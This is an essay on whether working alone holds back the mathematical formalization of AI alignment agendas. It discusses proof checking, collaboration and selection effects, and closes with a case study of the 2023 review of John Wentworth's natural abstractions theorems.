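# Whether working alone limits the mathematical formalization of AI alignment ideas

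## What it means to formalize an alignment idea, and to work on it alone

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the aims that people intend for them. Much of it is experimental, but researchers in a smaller branch, agent foundations, try to define agents, goals and concepts mathematically, hoping to prove theorems that will hold for systems nobody has built yet. Several agendas in this branch (programmes of linked questions and results that run for years, usually under their founders' names) began with one person, often on a grant, and remained intuitions and outlines of proofs for years. The founders may have got stuck because they worked alone. Testing this requires first knowing what they were trying to produce, and what "stuck" and "alone" mean in each case.

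### Why words such as "goal" and "agent" need mathematics

John Wentworth, whose own agenda concerns abstraction, makes a widely linked argument for the mathematics in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022). He begins with Goodhart's law, which says that a proxy stops being a good proxy once someone optimizes for it. In his story, Soviet planners reward a nail factory for the number of nails and get tiny, useless ones, then switch to total weight and get lumps of steel. When people train a system on their own labels of "good" and "bad" outcomes, its target is also a proxy, and a powerful system would optimize for it very hard.

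Wentworth argues that some definitions survive that pressure. Suppose engineers want a device whose radio emissions reveal nothing about its internal signals. If they only ensure that the two have zero correlation, an adversary can still extract information with more complicated statistics, because correlation measures linear relationships and can miss others entirely. For example, if X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and Y is X², their correlation is zero even though X determines Y. Zero mutual information is a stronger condition. It holds only when knowing one quantity doesn't change the probabilities of the other, so no analysis of the emissions could tell an adversary anything about the signals. Wentworth calls such a robust formulation the "True Name" of a concept, and he wants True Names for optimization, goals, world models and abstraction. He concedes that people sometimes manage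 without one, since markets produced decent nails long before anyone had a robust theory of markets. But markets also failed repeatedly along the way, and he thinks that with powerful AI, people might notice the failure too late.

One reader asked why a search for human values should lead to topics as remote as world models. Wentworth answered in the comments under *Why Agent Foundations?* with an imaginary conversation in which a philosopher mentions that Alice and Bob both want an apple. Before the philosopher gets to his question, others come up, starting with what wanting is. Perhaps it is having a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome. The inputs to Alice's function are variables in her model of the world, which raises the question of what makes one of those variables stand for an actual apple rather than some pattern in her senses.

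Outsiders have doubted that this work leads anywhere. Alex Altair, the founder of Dovetail, a small agent foundations group, tried to explain it to them in *Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025). He granted that researchers like him are still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones, and wrote that he could hardly think of an experiment that would help. A long anonymous reply objected that consistent mathematics is easy to produce. For every model that captures a complicated system, it argued, a great many similar-looking ones do not, and only testing them against data can tell them apart. Altair had compared his field to the theory of computation, and the critic answered that computation may be a rare case of an intuitive notion with a neat definition. Another commenter listed information theory and Turing machines among the concepts that people did reach largely by thinking.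 The dispute matters for solo research because if "agent" has no neat definition, an agenda about agents will stay informal however many people join it.

### A coin, from intuition to machine-checked proof

Formalization means turning an informal idea into exact definitions, stated theorems or conjectures, and proofs. The claim that a fair coin comes up heads about half the time is not about alignment, but it is simple enough to follow through each of these steps.

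Formalization starts with only examples and a hunch. For instance, a fair coin may well land heads seven times in ten tosses, but it never seems to land heads seven thousand times in ten thousand.

A definition has to specify what "fair" and "about half" mean. Let each toss be a random variable that equals 1 for heads or 0 for tails, with probability 1/2 each, let the tosses be independent, and write Sₙ for the number of heads in n tosses. "About half" should refer to the share of heads, Sₙ/n, which approaches 1/2 as n grows. It can't mean "exactly half", because the probability of an exact split falls from 50% for two tosses to about 25% for ten and 8% for a hundred. Nor can it mean that the number of heads stays within some fixed distance of n/2, because the typical gap grows with the square root of n.

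With that choice made, one can state a conjecture that is either true or false: for every margin ε > 0, the probability that Sₙ/n differs from 1/2 by at least ε tends to zero as n grows. A proof sketch outlines why a claim should hold but leaves steps or conditions unstated. A sketch for this conjecture might be that heads and tails tend to cancel, so the average varies less and less and large deviations become rare.

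A written proof supplies the missing parts. The variance of a single toss (its mean squared distance from its average) is 1/4. Variances of independent quantities add, so Sₙ has variance n/4 and the share Sₙ/n has variance 1/(4n). Chebyshev's inequality bounds the probability of a deviation of at least ε by the variance divided by ε², here 1/(4nε²). For any fixed ε, this bound shrinks to zero as n grows. With 10,000 tosses, the chance that the share misses one half by five percentage points or more is at most 1%.

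The next step is checking, in which someone or something other than the author looks for errors in a definition, statement or proof. A careful reader would ask where the coin proof uses independence, because the sketch never mentioned it. If the first toss is fair and every later toss copies it, each toss still has probability 1/2 of landing heads, but the share of heads is always 0 or 1. The theorem is therefore false without independence or a similar condition.

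Last, someone can rewrite the argument for a proof assistant, software such as Lean that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules. This is laborious. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (DeDeo and Duede, 2026) compares the human and Lean proofs of a recent result, the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture. The human proof has about 13,000 words and seventeen labelled statements, while the Lean version has at least 910 separate declarations. Altair looked for contractors to put two known theorems into Lean and concluded, in *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* (2025), that it would cost far too much for what it would deliver.

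Real work seldom goes through these steps in order. A proof that refuses to close often sends people back to the definition.

### Where an agenda can stall

Some agendas have no definition yet. In a 2025 call for fellows, Dovetail described nearly all its ideas as "pre-mathematical", so they must first be translated into a suitable formalism. At that stage there is nothing for a referee or a proof assistant to check. The work needs examples, and people who are good at choosing definitions. Once there is a conjecture, proving it may take a technique that a specialist in another field already knows. The conjecture may also be false, in which case the useful contribution is a counterexample.

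A false proof is harder to spot from outside, because an agenda that contains one seems to be going well. DeDeo and Duede give an example of a false proof of a true theorem. To show that there is no largest prime, someone multiplies all the numbers up to N, adds one, observes that none of the numbers from 2 to N divides the result, and concludes that the result is prime. But for N = 5 the result is 121, which is 11 × 11. A competent reader can catch this error, and a proof assistant would reject the step.

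Neither is sure to catch a correct theorem about the wrong thing. DeDeo and Duede recount an early attempt to prove quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about prime numbers, in the proof assistant Isabelle. A mistake in the definition of "prime" meant that no number was prime, so the software accepted a proof that applied to no numbers. People who formalize mathematics guard against this by trying their definitions on many test cases, which makes them more confident but never quite certain.

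Wentworth described an alignment example in the podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (AXRP, 2022). Certain theorems seem to imply that any trading system nobody can pump money out of maximizes expected utility, the probability-weighted average of some numerical score over outcomes. He asked what score a financial market maximizes, and eventually came across an existing result that even an ideal market need not have one. A definition of "agent" that many researchers had taken for granted therefore failed on an ordinary case. Wentworth found the case himself and took the theorem from the literature, so this kind of test does not always require a colleague.

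### Kinds of working alone, and who pays for it

In solo research, one person sets the direction and does nearly all the mathematics, though others may comment on it. An independent researcher works outside a university, company or research institute and lives on grants or savings. The two often go together, but an independent researcher can have co-authors, and a professor can work solo.

One solo author may post to a large audience that includes trained mathematicians, while another may have readers who like the idea but cannot judge the proof, which for checking purposes is close to having no readers. A founder with assistants is harder to classify. Dovetail's first fellowship paid four people $25 an hour, for about 1,000 hours of research by mid-February 2025, but all four had different projects, and Altair admitted in the retrospective that he could not keep up with the technical side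 of them. The fellows read papers and textbooks together, but their mathematical work was closer to several solo projects than to one joint project. A pair is not solo under the definition above, yet two people who share every assumption may get as little outside checking as one. The number of people involved is small in any case. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, puts that whole agenda at between one and ten full-time workers.

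A few institutions recur in these histories. The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants, many of them to individuals. EA Funds, the grant-maker that housed it, reports more than 820 grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million. The fund's managers announced in 2026 that they were shutting it down (*Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*). MATS is a nonprofit that places trainee scholars, now called "fellows", with established researchers. Its autumn 2026 cohort runs for ten weeks. Dovetail grew out of a $60,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund and now runs ten-week fellowships in mathematical alignment research with money from ARIA, a British government research agency.

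The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Berkeley nonprofit and, by its own account, the first organization to work on alignment as a technical problem. In June 2024 it announced that it was parting ways with its agent foundations researchers. ILIAD is a mathematically oriented alignment conference. Wentworth spoke at the first one, in 2024. The organizers planned for 150 to 200 people at the third, in August 2026.

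### Forum posts and journal referees

These researchers publish mostly on LessWrong, a public discussion site, and sometimes on arXiv, an online archive that posts papers without refereeing them. Altair considers the community's low rate of academic publication "mostly an error".

At a journal, an editor picks one or more specialists to read the proof and report on it, and the paper waits, often for many months, until they approve. Referees miss things, and DeDeo and Duede observe that proofs in leading journals are full of gaps and tacit assumptions and fairly often contain local mistakes. On a forum, though, nobody is assigned to check the proof. Readers comment quickly on whatever interests them, and a popular post may contain a proof that only its author has worked through.

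The comments can still be very good. Under *Why Agent Foundations?* one reader argued that "precise" was the wrong word for what makes a True Name useful, and Wentworth changed it to "robust". Another objected that finite data can never confirm zero mutual information. Wentworth replied that Goodhart's law concerns proxies that fail badly somewhere, and that a small error everywhere does little harm. If a proxy never differs from the true utility by more than ε, the option that maximizes the proxy has a true utility within 2ε of the best available, because the proxy can overrate the chosen option by at most ε and underrate the best one by at most ε. The objector answered that finite samples do not guarantee a good approximation either. Readers had thus corrected a definition and drawn out a small lemma and its limits, but they were checking claims of a sentence or two, and checking a twenty-page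 proof is much more work for a volunteer.

### Three suspected shortages

If working alone limits formalization, the cause could be a lack of collaborators, checking, or expertise. Without collaborators, the researcher has to invent the definitions and proofs alone. Without checking, nobody but the author looks for errors. Expertise means the mathematics that the problem needs, including research skills as well as technique. Vanessa Kosoy, who founded the learning-theoretic agenda, listed the experience she wanted from trainees in MATS's *Agent Foundations*: proving difficult original theorems, making vague ideas rigorous, and searching the literature for prior work and for whatever they did not yet know.

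These shortages can occur separately. A trained mathematician may lack only colleagues, while a group of beginners may lack most of what the work requires except colleagues. Someone with no colleagues can still check proofs with a proof assistant. The shortages should also have different effects, such as a conjecture that goes unproved for years or a false proof that nobody notices.

In practice, weak expertise and working alone tend to occur together. In an earlier advertisement, *Work with me on agent foundations*, Altair put his own mathematics at the level of a second-year graduate student and warned applicants that they might know more than he did. In the retrospective, he wrote that three years of research had not produced a result. Weak expertise could explain that, and so could the lack of a true co-author on any one problem. He attributed the fellowship's lack of papers partly to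 his own skill, but also said that agent foundations seems to need more than three months to yield anything worth communicating. By April 2026, Dovetail was recruiting through the Oxford Mathematical Institute for people with strong mathematical research ability, with or without experience in AI safety.

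## How a missing collaborator could stall a proof, and what else could

A shortage of collaborators, expertise or checking can explain a stalled agenda only if it could keep researchers from producing definitions and proofs. Each of the three plausibly could, and so could several factors unrelated to working alone.

### What a collaborator, an expert and a checker each add

In the coin example, suppose a researcher believes that heads and tails "cancel out" but has got no further. A collaborator can take half the work, for example by looking for sequences of tosses that break the claim while the researcher looks for a proof. To divide it this way, they first have to agree on what the claim is. The researcher then has to decide whether "cancel out" refers to the share of heads or the number, because the claim is true only of the share. The collaborator needs no special knowledge to prompt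 this decision and helps simply by not already having the researcher's unstated idea of what the phrase means.

Collaborators who split the work have to coordinate it. *Co-contributorship Network and Division of Labor in Individual Scientific Collaborations* (2019) cites Adam Smith for the idea that division of labour raises productivity, and the economists Becker and Murphy for the idea that coordination limits this gain, since it can take a great deal of effort when tasks are complex and depend on each other. Early formalization involves tasks of this kind, because changing a definition can undo a colleague's half-finished proof.

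A collaborator with the relevant expertise shortens the search for a proof. A founder who doesn't know Chebyshev's inequality could spend months trying to bound the deviations. A probabilist would suggest the inequality in a minute, but a collaborator who didn't know it either wouldn't save any time.

The economist Benjamin Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, gives a general reason to expect such gaps. As knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. People can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for new work, or learn a narrower field, which makes them depend on others. Jones uses the example of the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and already had a collaborator, Stan Mazor, but neither really had the expertise to turn their architecture into a working chip. Federico Faggin was probably the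 only person in the world who did.

Jones writes about inventors, and a field as young as agent foundations may have little of its own to learn. Most of the learning is probably in the neighbouring fields whose theorems it borrows, such as probability and learning theory. In *Big Math and the One-Brain Barrier*, Carette, Farmer and colleagues (2019) similarly argue that mathematical research is reaching the limit of what one person has the time and memory to learn. One of their main examples, the classification of finite simple groups, has a proof of over 10,000 pages. A twenty-page alignment proof is far shorter, so length alone is unlikely to stop a solo founder. They also concede, citing a classic book on software projects, that adding people can slow a team down because everyone has more to explain.

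A checker helps more the earlier they find an error, because an author who believes a false lemma will prove more results from it and choose problems that assume it. If a reader finds the error in the first month, the author loses one lemma, but by the third year the author may lose most of the agenda. Mathematicians don't have to be right the first time, but someone eventually has to check their proofs. *Proofs, Reliable Processes, and Justification in Mathematics* (Hamami, 2020) describes the standard as one that applies over time, so that mathematicians eventually correct the proofs they can repair and reject the rest.

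### Thurston on why proofs need a community

William Thurston's *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* gives a much-quoted account of how mathematicians depend on each other. Thurston, a Fields medallist in geometry and topology, was also defending himself, because Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticized speculative mathematics in print and used his geometrization theorem as an example. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes that people who quote him often forget this context.

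Thurston recalls that as a new graduate student he didn't really understand what a proof was, and that he learned by going to seminars and asking people. Specialists relied on results that perhaps nobody had written down, and they knew that certain published theorems were false. Someone who works alone from the literature may not learn about the unwritten results or the errors. Thurston thought people were poor at checking formal correctness but good at sensing where an argument might be weak. People also convey ideas much faster in person. Within a subfield, a proof that takes minutes to explain to a colleague might fill an hour's talk or a paper of 15 to 20 pages, which other specialists would need hours or days to read.

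Working alone can also hurt morale. According to Thurston, most mathematicians have trouble staying excited about a subject unless colleagues share the excitement, even when they are making progress. *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* (2023) treats his story as one example of a broader pattern, in which mathematicians choose problems that promise a "contact of minds" with an audience. So a solo founder might stop working on a proof out of loneliness, or drift toward topics that forum readers can follow.

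Thurston's own career fits this only in part. In the theory of foliations, he proved major theorems faster than he could write them up, and then other mathematicians left the field. He blamed papers that were hard for newcomers to read and a shortage of credit for anyone else, rather than a lack of open questions. With geometrization, he spent his time explaining instead. He mailed notes to about 1,200 people, many of whom ran seminars on them, and some wrote back that they had needed three weeks to work out the details of one section. But he got almost no feedback when he published papers with the substantive parts of the proof, which suggests that a founder can have a large, keen audience and still have too few people checking the work.

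Jaffe and Quinn replied, in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, that Thurston had steered the discussion away from "truth in advertising" in published research and from the goal of getting proofs into the written record. Their concern probably matters more in a small field than in topology. Topologists accepted Thurston's theorem early partly because experts had spent a lot of time going through the proof with him and could vouch for it. A research agenda with only a handful of people working on it may have nobody who can do that, which would leave outsiders with only the written proof.

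### How much a checker could matter

As a made-up example, suppose a proof has 40 steps, and the author gets each one wrong with probability 1%, independently of the others. The chance that all 40 are right is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%, so about 33% of such proofs contain an error.

A checker who catches 60% of the faulty proofs and never rejects a sound one would cut the share of all proofs with undetected faults from 33% to about 13%. A second checker who is just as good, and whose oversights are unrelated to the first's, would cut it to about 5%. But if both have the same blind spots, the second catches only the faulty proofs that the first already caught, and the share stays at about 13%.

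Errors do more damage when results depend on each other. If an agenda consists of four such proofs, each using the one before, all four are sound only about 20% of the time. If one checker reads each proof and the author fixes the errors found before starting the next, the figure rises to about 57%.

Real proofs are more reliable than this arithmetic suggests. Avigad (2019), in *Reliability of mathematical inference*, does the same kind of arithmetic for longer derivations and asks how mathematics can be reliable. Part of his answer is that mathematicians break proofs into parts that a reader can check separately, state lemmas boldly enough that mistakes are easy to spot, and look for several ways to prove a result. Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, treat proofs as networks of claims, in which several paths can lead to the same claim. If the 40 steps form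 two separate 20-step arguments for the same conclusion, each argument fails about 18% of the time, but both fail only about 3% of the time.

Viteri and DeDeo examined 48 proofs written with the proof assistant Coq, plus four human texts, and found that their structure could support near-certainty even when the reader doubts individual steps. Their model describes how people become confident, and they point out that the same process can support false beliefs. The process also fails if the reader trusts the conclusion far more than the steps, because belief in the proof then rests on the conclusion alone. This is a risk for a founder who is already sure of the main thesis.

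A faulty proof may also have a true conclusion. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, an essay that collects anecdotes about mistaken proofs, repeats a remark attributed to Ralph Boas, who edited *Mathematical Reviews*, that most of the new results were true but perhaps half the proofs were wrong. Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting David Hilbert's papers for a collected edition, and she could repair all but one without major changes to the theorems. But Hilbert had excellent instincts, and he mostly worked on objects that mathematicians understood well. Someone proving things about a new definition of "agent" has less reason to expect a theorem to be true if its proof is wrong.

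### Why a co-author is not an outside check

The gap between 5% and 13% depends entirely on whether two people miss the same errors. Isaac Newton once gave two proofs of the same result in probability, a correct one that listed the cases and a more abstract one that was completely wrong. Readers missed the error for more than 250 years, so in the calculation all of them together would count as little more than one checker. DeDeo and Duede make a similar point when they discuss matching human proofs to computer proofs. They argue that several kinds of evidence are most useful when each can fail independently of the others.

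A co-author has usually helped choose the definitions, has heard the founder explain away the awkward steps, and wants the theorem to be true. A co-author of several years is therefore probably closer to the 13% case as a second reader. A new co-author can be a much better reader. In 1979 the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, in hospital after eye surgery, asked his colleague Joni to help fix a few mistakes in a draft. She read it for twenty minutes and told him it was all wrong. She then corrected every mistake, and the paper was published.

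Co-authors can also prevent errors by having the founder explain each step while working on the proof. If that halves the error rate per step to 0.5%, the share of faulty proofs falls from 33% to 18% before outside review. An outside checker who catches 60% of the remaining faulty proofs would lower the share to about 7%.

Outsiders, though, may not understand the proof. At a workshop in 1980, Thurston could explain some parts of his argument to topologists in two minutes, but analysts needed an hour's lecture before they began to follow. Analysts needed only two minutes for other parts, and there were some that nobody there could have grasped within an hour. An outsider without the background is unlikely to catch close to 60% of errors, however independent they are, and giving someone that background takes time that a volunteer may not have.

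### Explanations that do not depend on working alone

Kosoy thinks the main bottleneck in theoretical work on alignment is that too few people are doing it. In a video interview with Will Petillo, she argued that experiments alone can't show how future systems will behave, because a trend may break beyond the data and people would need a theory to foresee that. She also argued that theorists need not wait for data, since algorithms are mathematical objects that can be studied mathematically. Her argument supports having more theorists in the field, and it would hold even if every existing agenda had stalled for some other reason.

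A proof may also stall because its concepts are not yet coherent. Early calculus relied on infinitesimals, which its users sometimes treated as zero and sometimes as very small but not zero. The concept was incoherent, but most of the results were right, and later mathematicians derived them again on firmer foundations. Many of the best mathematicians in Europe used calculus before then, so a lack of collaborators or expertise probably doesn't explain why those foundations took so long. If "agent" or "abstraction" is in a similar state, a new collaborator will mostly produce more definitions that someone later has to replace.

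Alternatively, the definitions may be fine and the problem too hard for anyone. The Jacobian conjecture is easy to state. It is roughly that a polynomial map can be inverted if a certain determinant, computed from the map's derivatives, is never zero. Ott-Heinrich Keller claimed a proof in 1939, and mathematicians treated the conjecture as a theorem until the 1960s, when Vitushkin constructed an example that invalidated all the proofs then known. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* quotes accounts in which Segre published three wrong proofs and Claude Chevalley reviewed a wrong proof and took it for correct. These experts had colleagues and reviewers. Precise conjectures may still be worth having where proofs are out of reach. Kosoy gives the example of cryptography, which relies on conjectures supported by very strong evidence.

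The founder may also prefer speed to rigour. Writing out a proof takes weeks, and someone who expects powerful AI soon may rather spend them on the next idea. Kosoy says MIRI turned to outreach and policy because its people believed there was no time left to develop the theory. Wentworth has defended the low formality of his own work as a choice. An agenda like that can look stalled to outsiders even when its founder is satisfied with its pace.

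Rewards also matter. Academic mathematicians get credit for theorems, and Thurston complained that this leaves other valuable work, such as explaining ideas, unrecognized. An independent researcher may face the opposite problem if a readable post helps their reputation or grant application as much as a checked proof would. In that case, money or credit for formal work might help more than a collaborator would.

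Finally, collaborators may join only agendas that are already close to results. Kosoy started out doing research in her free time and posting it on LessWrong. She was then invited to workshops, and eventually MIRI told her that she was doing nice work and offered to pay for it. The funding let her spend less time on other things, but it came after she had shown what she could do. Potential co-authors presumably look for the same evidence of ability.

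### What each explanation predicts

In the table, a co-author has the same training as the founder and shares the work, an expert brings missing knowledge but does not stay, and a checker only looks for errors.

| Why the agenda has stalled | Add a co-author | Add an expert | Add a checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collaborator | Definitions and proofs appear that the founder could have followed all along | A few useful pointers that the founder has no time to pursue | Fewer errors, but no faster progress |
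| Missing expertise | Two people stuck at the same step | A quick proof from a known theorem, or quick news that the claim is false | Errors that the founder cannot repair |
| No checking | Some corrections, fewer as the two come to think alike | Corrections within the expert's own field | Corrected or withdrawn claims, and changes to the work built on them |
| Concepts not ready | More definitions, which keep changing | Correct theorems about the wrong thing | Objections to definitions more than to steps |
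| Hard for everyone | Partial results, with the main claim still open | Known methods that fail | False proofs exposed and not replaced |
| Founder prefers speed | More ideas, unless the co-author writes out the proofs | A useful theorem that nobody writes up | Errors that the founder admits and leaves |
| Little reward for formal work | A co-author who leaves unless someone offers pay or credit | Little interest in helping | Few volunteers until someone pays |
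| People join only near success | A result soon afterwards that was coming anyway | The same | Few errors found, because the work was already sound |

A new collaborator usually provides more than one kind of help. A co-author with a doctorate in probability brings company, technical skill and the ability to check the founder's work all at once, so even if the work really improves after she joins, that doesn't show which of these the founder lacked.

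Selection is a worse problem, because it can make collaboration appear to help when it has no effect. Suppose five of twenty stalled agendas will produce a theorem within a year whoever works on them, and the other fifteen will not. Collaborators are good at spotting promising work, so they join four of the five that will succeed and only one of the others. A year later, four of the five agendas with a collaborator have a theorem, compared with one of the fifteen without, even though the collaborators made no difference.

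The bias can also run in the opposite direction. *A Model of Collaboration Network Formation with Heterogenous Skills* (2011) predicts more collaboration on harder problems, because each person has a smaller share of the skills needed. If so, joint projects will tend to be harder than solo ones, and simply comparing their success rates will understate what collaborators add.

Confounding is also possible, because something else that affects the result may change around the time a collaborator joins. The grant that pays a co-author may also let the founder give up a day job. Founders learn more mathematics over the years, and proof software improves. Some results come by luck. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* reports, as a preliminary observation, that the time mathematicians take to solve a conjecture roughly fits a constant chance of success in each period, however long they have already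 tried. If that chance were 15% a year, an agenda with nothing to show after five years would still have a 28% chance of a result in the next two, even if nobody joined.

Dates alone are therefore weak evidence, and it is more useful to know what the newcomer did. If a founder was stuck on one step for years and a specialist supplied it from a theorem in her own field, the founder probably lacked the expertise. If the founder had built on an error until an outsider found it, the problem was a lack of checking. If progress also sped up on questions the newcomer never touched, the cause was probably something else, such as money or a better definition. The cleanest comparison would need collaborators who arrive or leave for reasons unrelated to the work's progress, such as illness.

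## An outside review of one person's agenda: natural abstractions in 2023

John Wentworth began working on natural abstractions around 2020, and the host of the AXRP podcast introduced him in 2022 as an independent researcher. He published his results in a long series of LessWrong posts, where a reader could easily mistake a conjecture for a theorem. In March 2023, Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan tried to separate the conjectures from the theorems in *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques*. They also tried to finish some of the proofs, and how far they got is evidence about what the agenda had lacked.

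Jenner wrote most of the text and broke the agenda into separate claims. Chan worked on one theorem and surveyed related research. Lang, then a MATS trainee, worked on another theorem and wrote most of the mathematics, including much of a technical appendix. They met Wentworth to check that they had understood him, and showed him a draft. In these conversations he told them several things they could not have learned from his posts.

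### Why different minds might share a concept

An abstraction keeps a little information about a system and drops the rest. A metal gear contains a vast number of atoms, each with its own velocity, but an engineer usually needs to know only how fast the gear turns, and perhaps its temperature. Wentworth's Natural Abstraction Hypothesis is that small summaries like these exist for most of the world, and that very different minds, human or artificial, will learn roughly the same ones. If so, an advanced AI would have something close to the human concept of a tree or a person, and people could refer to those concepts when specifying its goals.

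He expects this because the gear's rotation affects things far away, while noise drowns out the motion of a single atom almost immediately, so nobody across the room can detect it. Wentworth's slides for the Topos Institute's *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* include the gas law, PV = nRT, in which four quantities summarize an enormous number of molecules. The gear's rotation is also redundant, since anyone could calculate it from any small patch of metal by dividing the atoms' average speed by their distance from the axis.

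Jenner, Lang and Chan split the hypothesis in two. The Universality Hypothesis is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions, and the Redundant Information Hypothesis is that these abstractions depend only on information that many parts of a system carry. The reviewers divided these into nine claims. The evidence for universality was mixed. The chess program AlphaZero had learned concepts that human players use, but neural networks with the same design, trained on the same data in the same order, sometimes learned different representations. One of Altair's fellows later argued against the hypothesis in *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024).

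### What the two main theorems state

The Telephone theorem takes its name from the game in which people whisper a message down a line. Call the original message X₀ and the later versions X₁, X₂ and so on. They form a Markov chain, meaning that each version depends on the earlier ones only through the version just before it. For any such chain of discrete or absolutely continuous variables, there are functions f₁, f₂, … with two properties:

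- For every t, fₜ(Xₜ) is as useful for predicting X₀ as Xₜ itself, so P(X₀ | Xₜ) = P(X₀ | fₜ(Xₜ)).
- As t grows, fₜ(Xₜ) converges in probability to some limit.

One can simply take fₜ(Xₜ) to be P(X₀ | Xₜ), the probabilities that a listener at step t should give to each possible original.

Suppose the message is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each person passes on the wrong digit 10% of the time. The first listener hears the original digit with probability 90%, the second with 82%, the fifth with 66% and the twentieth with 51%. The listeners' beliefs approach 50–50, and in the limit the digit is lost. If everyone copied perfectly, every listener would be certain of the digit. The theorem guarantees only that beliefs converge, which they do in both cases.

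The proof tracks mutual information, which here measures how much Xₜ reveals about X₀. This can never increase along the line or fall below zero, so it levels off. Once it has nearly leveled off, someone who has heard the later of two late versions would learn almost nothing more about X₀ from the earlier one, so listeners at the two points must hold nearly the same beliefs about X₀.

The other theorem concerns short summaries of data. Wentworth's *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* gives the example of estimating the mean and variance of a normal distribution, where two numbers can replace any number of measurements. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. The classical Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem (Koopman, 1936, *On distributions admitting a sufficient statistic*) is roughly that for independent samples, a summary of fixed size exists only if the distribution belongs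 to the exponential family. In that family, the probability formula combines the unknown parameters with the data only through a few sums inside an exponent. If a coin has an unknown chance p of heads, a particular sequence of n tosses with S heads has probability (1−p)ⁿ · exp[S · log(p/(1−p))]. The number of heads therefore contains everything the sequence reveals about p.

Wentworth's generalization drops the requirement that the samples be independent. In Lang's version, X consists of n continuous variables, Θ stands for the unknown parameters, and P(X | Θ) is a product of positive factors ψᵢ, each involving only some neighbouring variables. Suppose that D numbers, with D much smaller than n, summarize everything that X reveals about Θ. Then

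P(X | Θ) = (1/Z(Θ)) · exp[U(Θ) · Σ gᵢ(X)] · h(X) · Π ψᵢ(X | Θ).

The sum runs over most of the factors and the product over a small set of exceptions. Each gᵢ depends on the same few variables as the factor it replaces, h does not depend on Θ, and Z makes the total probability equal 1. If the neighbourhoods are also small, the distribution is in the exponential family except for relatively few variables.

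Wentworth wanted the exponential family form because he hoped to compute the abstractions in real systems and compare them. A full table of probabilities for 100 patches of wood in a chair, each with ten possible states, would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries, while an exponential family needs only a list of functions and their weights.

### Proofs that somebody had to write out

Wentworth had published reasonably detailed sketches of both theorems about a year and a half before the review, but nobody had turned them into full proofs. Chan then proved the Telephone theorem, and Lang proved the generalized Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, though some regularity conditions in Lang's proof still needed clarifying. Chan's argument relies on standard facts about mutual information and distances between distributions, so the Telephone theorem had probably gone unproved more because nobody had taken the time than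 because it required rare knowledge. Lang's statement also covers undirected networks, a case Wentworth had not written down, although it followed easily from his strategy.

Writing out the Telephone theorem also showed that the summary it describes, P(X₀ | Xₜ), can be any size. If everyone in the line copies a thousand-page book perfectly, the theorem holds and the summary at the far end is the whole book. Wentworth had cited the theorem as support for the claim that distant parts of a system interact only through a low-dimensional summary, and had called a claim of this kind "basically proven". He conceded in the comments that he had been "a bit overexcited".

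He had also written in a project update that information survives only in quantities that are exactly equal between two parts of the system. The appendix points out that exact equality may never occur. Suppose the first person in the line makes a mistake 1% of the time, the second 0.1%, the third 0.01% and so on. The chance that anyone makes a mistake is below 1.2%, so the digit nearly always survives, even though nobody is certain to copy it correctly. Wentworth had explained this in his original post but left it out of the later summary.

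The claims about redundant information had more serious problems. Wentworth had defined redundant information as whatever the variables still reveal about their original values after repeated resampling. Each step of resampling picks one variable and redraws it at random given the values of all the others. He later proposed another definition, the minimal latent, the smallest latent variable that makes all the parts independent of each other once its value is known. He argued that minimal latents and the summaries in the Telephone theorem both contain only redundant information, which would have connected his three approaches.

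Jenner, Lang and Chan found only rudimentary sketches of these arguments and did not complete them. Someone first had to decide in what sense the resampling converges, and to what. Nor had anyone shown that minimal latents exist in a wide range of realistic systems. An extra pair of hands could have worked on these questions, but the work would have included choosing definitions as well as filling in steps. (Natural latents, Wentworth's later theory, handle approximation.)

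### A result that failed

Wentworth also hoped to link the generalized theorem to redundant information, which would have given natural abstractions the convenient exponential form. He mentioned a proof in a 2022 update on his plans, but later told the reviewers that the proof was wrong and gave an 80% chance that the statement itself was false.

The link depended on another theorem, which said that resampling preserves the sparse network of connections between the variables. That seems to be the first theorem in his post on redundant information, and he told the reviewers that its proof sketch was also wrong. If it is the same theorem, one unsound result had already invalidated another that relied on it.

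Wentworth knew about these errors before the review reported them. An earlier check might still have spared him the announcement. Anyone who had read only the posts could have kept using the results.

### Definitions that depend on the description

All of Wentworth's definitions start from a list of variables, and the reviewers showed that a different list can give a different answer. Their example has two particles that are always on the same side of zero. For instance, a coin toss could place both particles near +10 or both near −10, each with its own normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. Either position reveals the side, so the two positions share almost exactly one bit of information. Redrawing one position given the other almost certainly leaves the particle on the same side, even after an extremely long run of such redraws.

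Physicists often describe a pair like this by its centre of mass and the distance vector between the particles. The centre still shows which side the particles are on. The vector, though, is only the difference between the two errors, so it doesn't depend on the side. For normal errors of equal size, it is also independent of their average. The two new variables therefore share no information, and if someone redraws the centre given the vector, it is equally likely to land on either side. The side no longer counts as redundant, even though the particles are the same as before.

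Wentworth replied that physics strongly favours one way of dividing up the world, because causes act locally, and that it makes no sense to mix the states of patches that are far apart. Jenner objected that a centre of mass mixes the positions of many particles, yet seems a perfectly reasonable variable. A physicist then joined the discussion after an acquaintance noticed how similar his research was. He was trying to define the branches of a quantum wavefunction by looking for information that many separate systems record. He had met the same problem and, like several others, had also chosen his variables by spatial locality. This gave Wentworth's answer some outside support, but the theorem was still missing.

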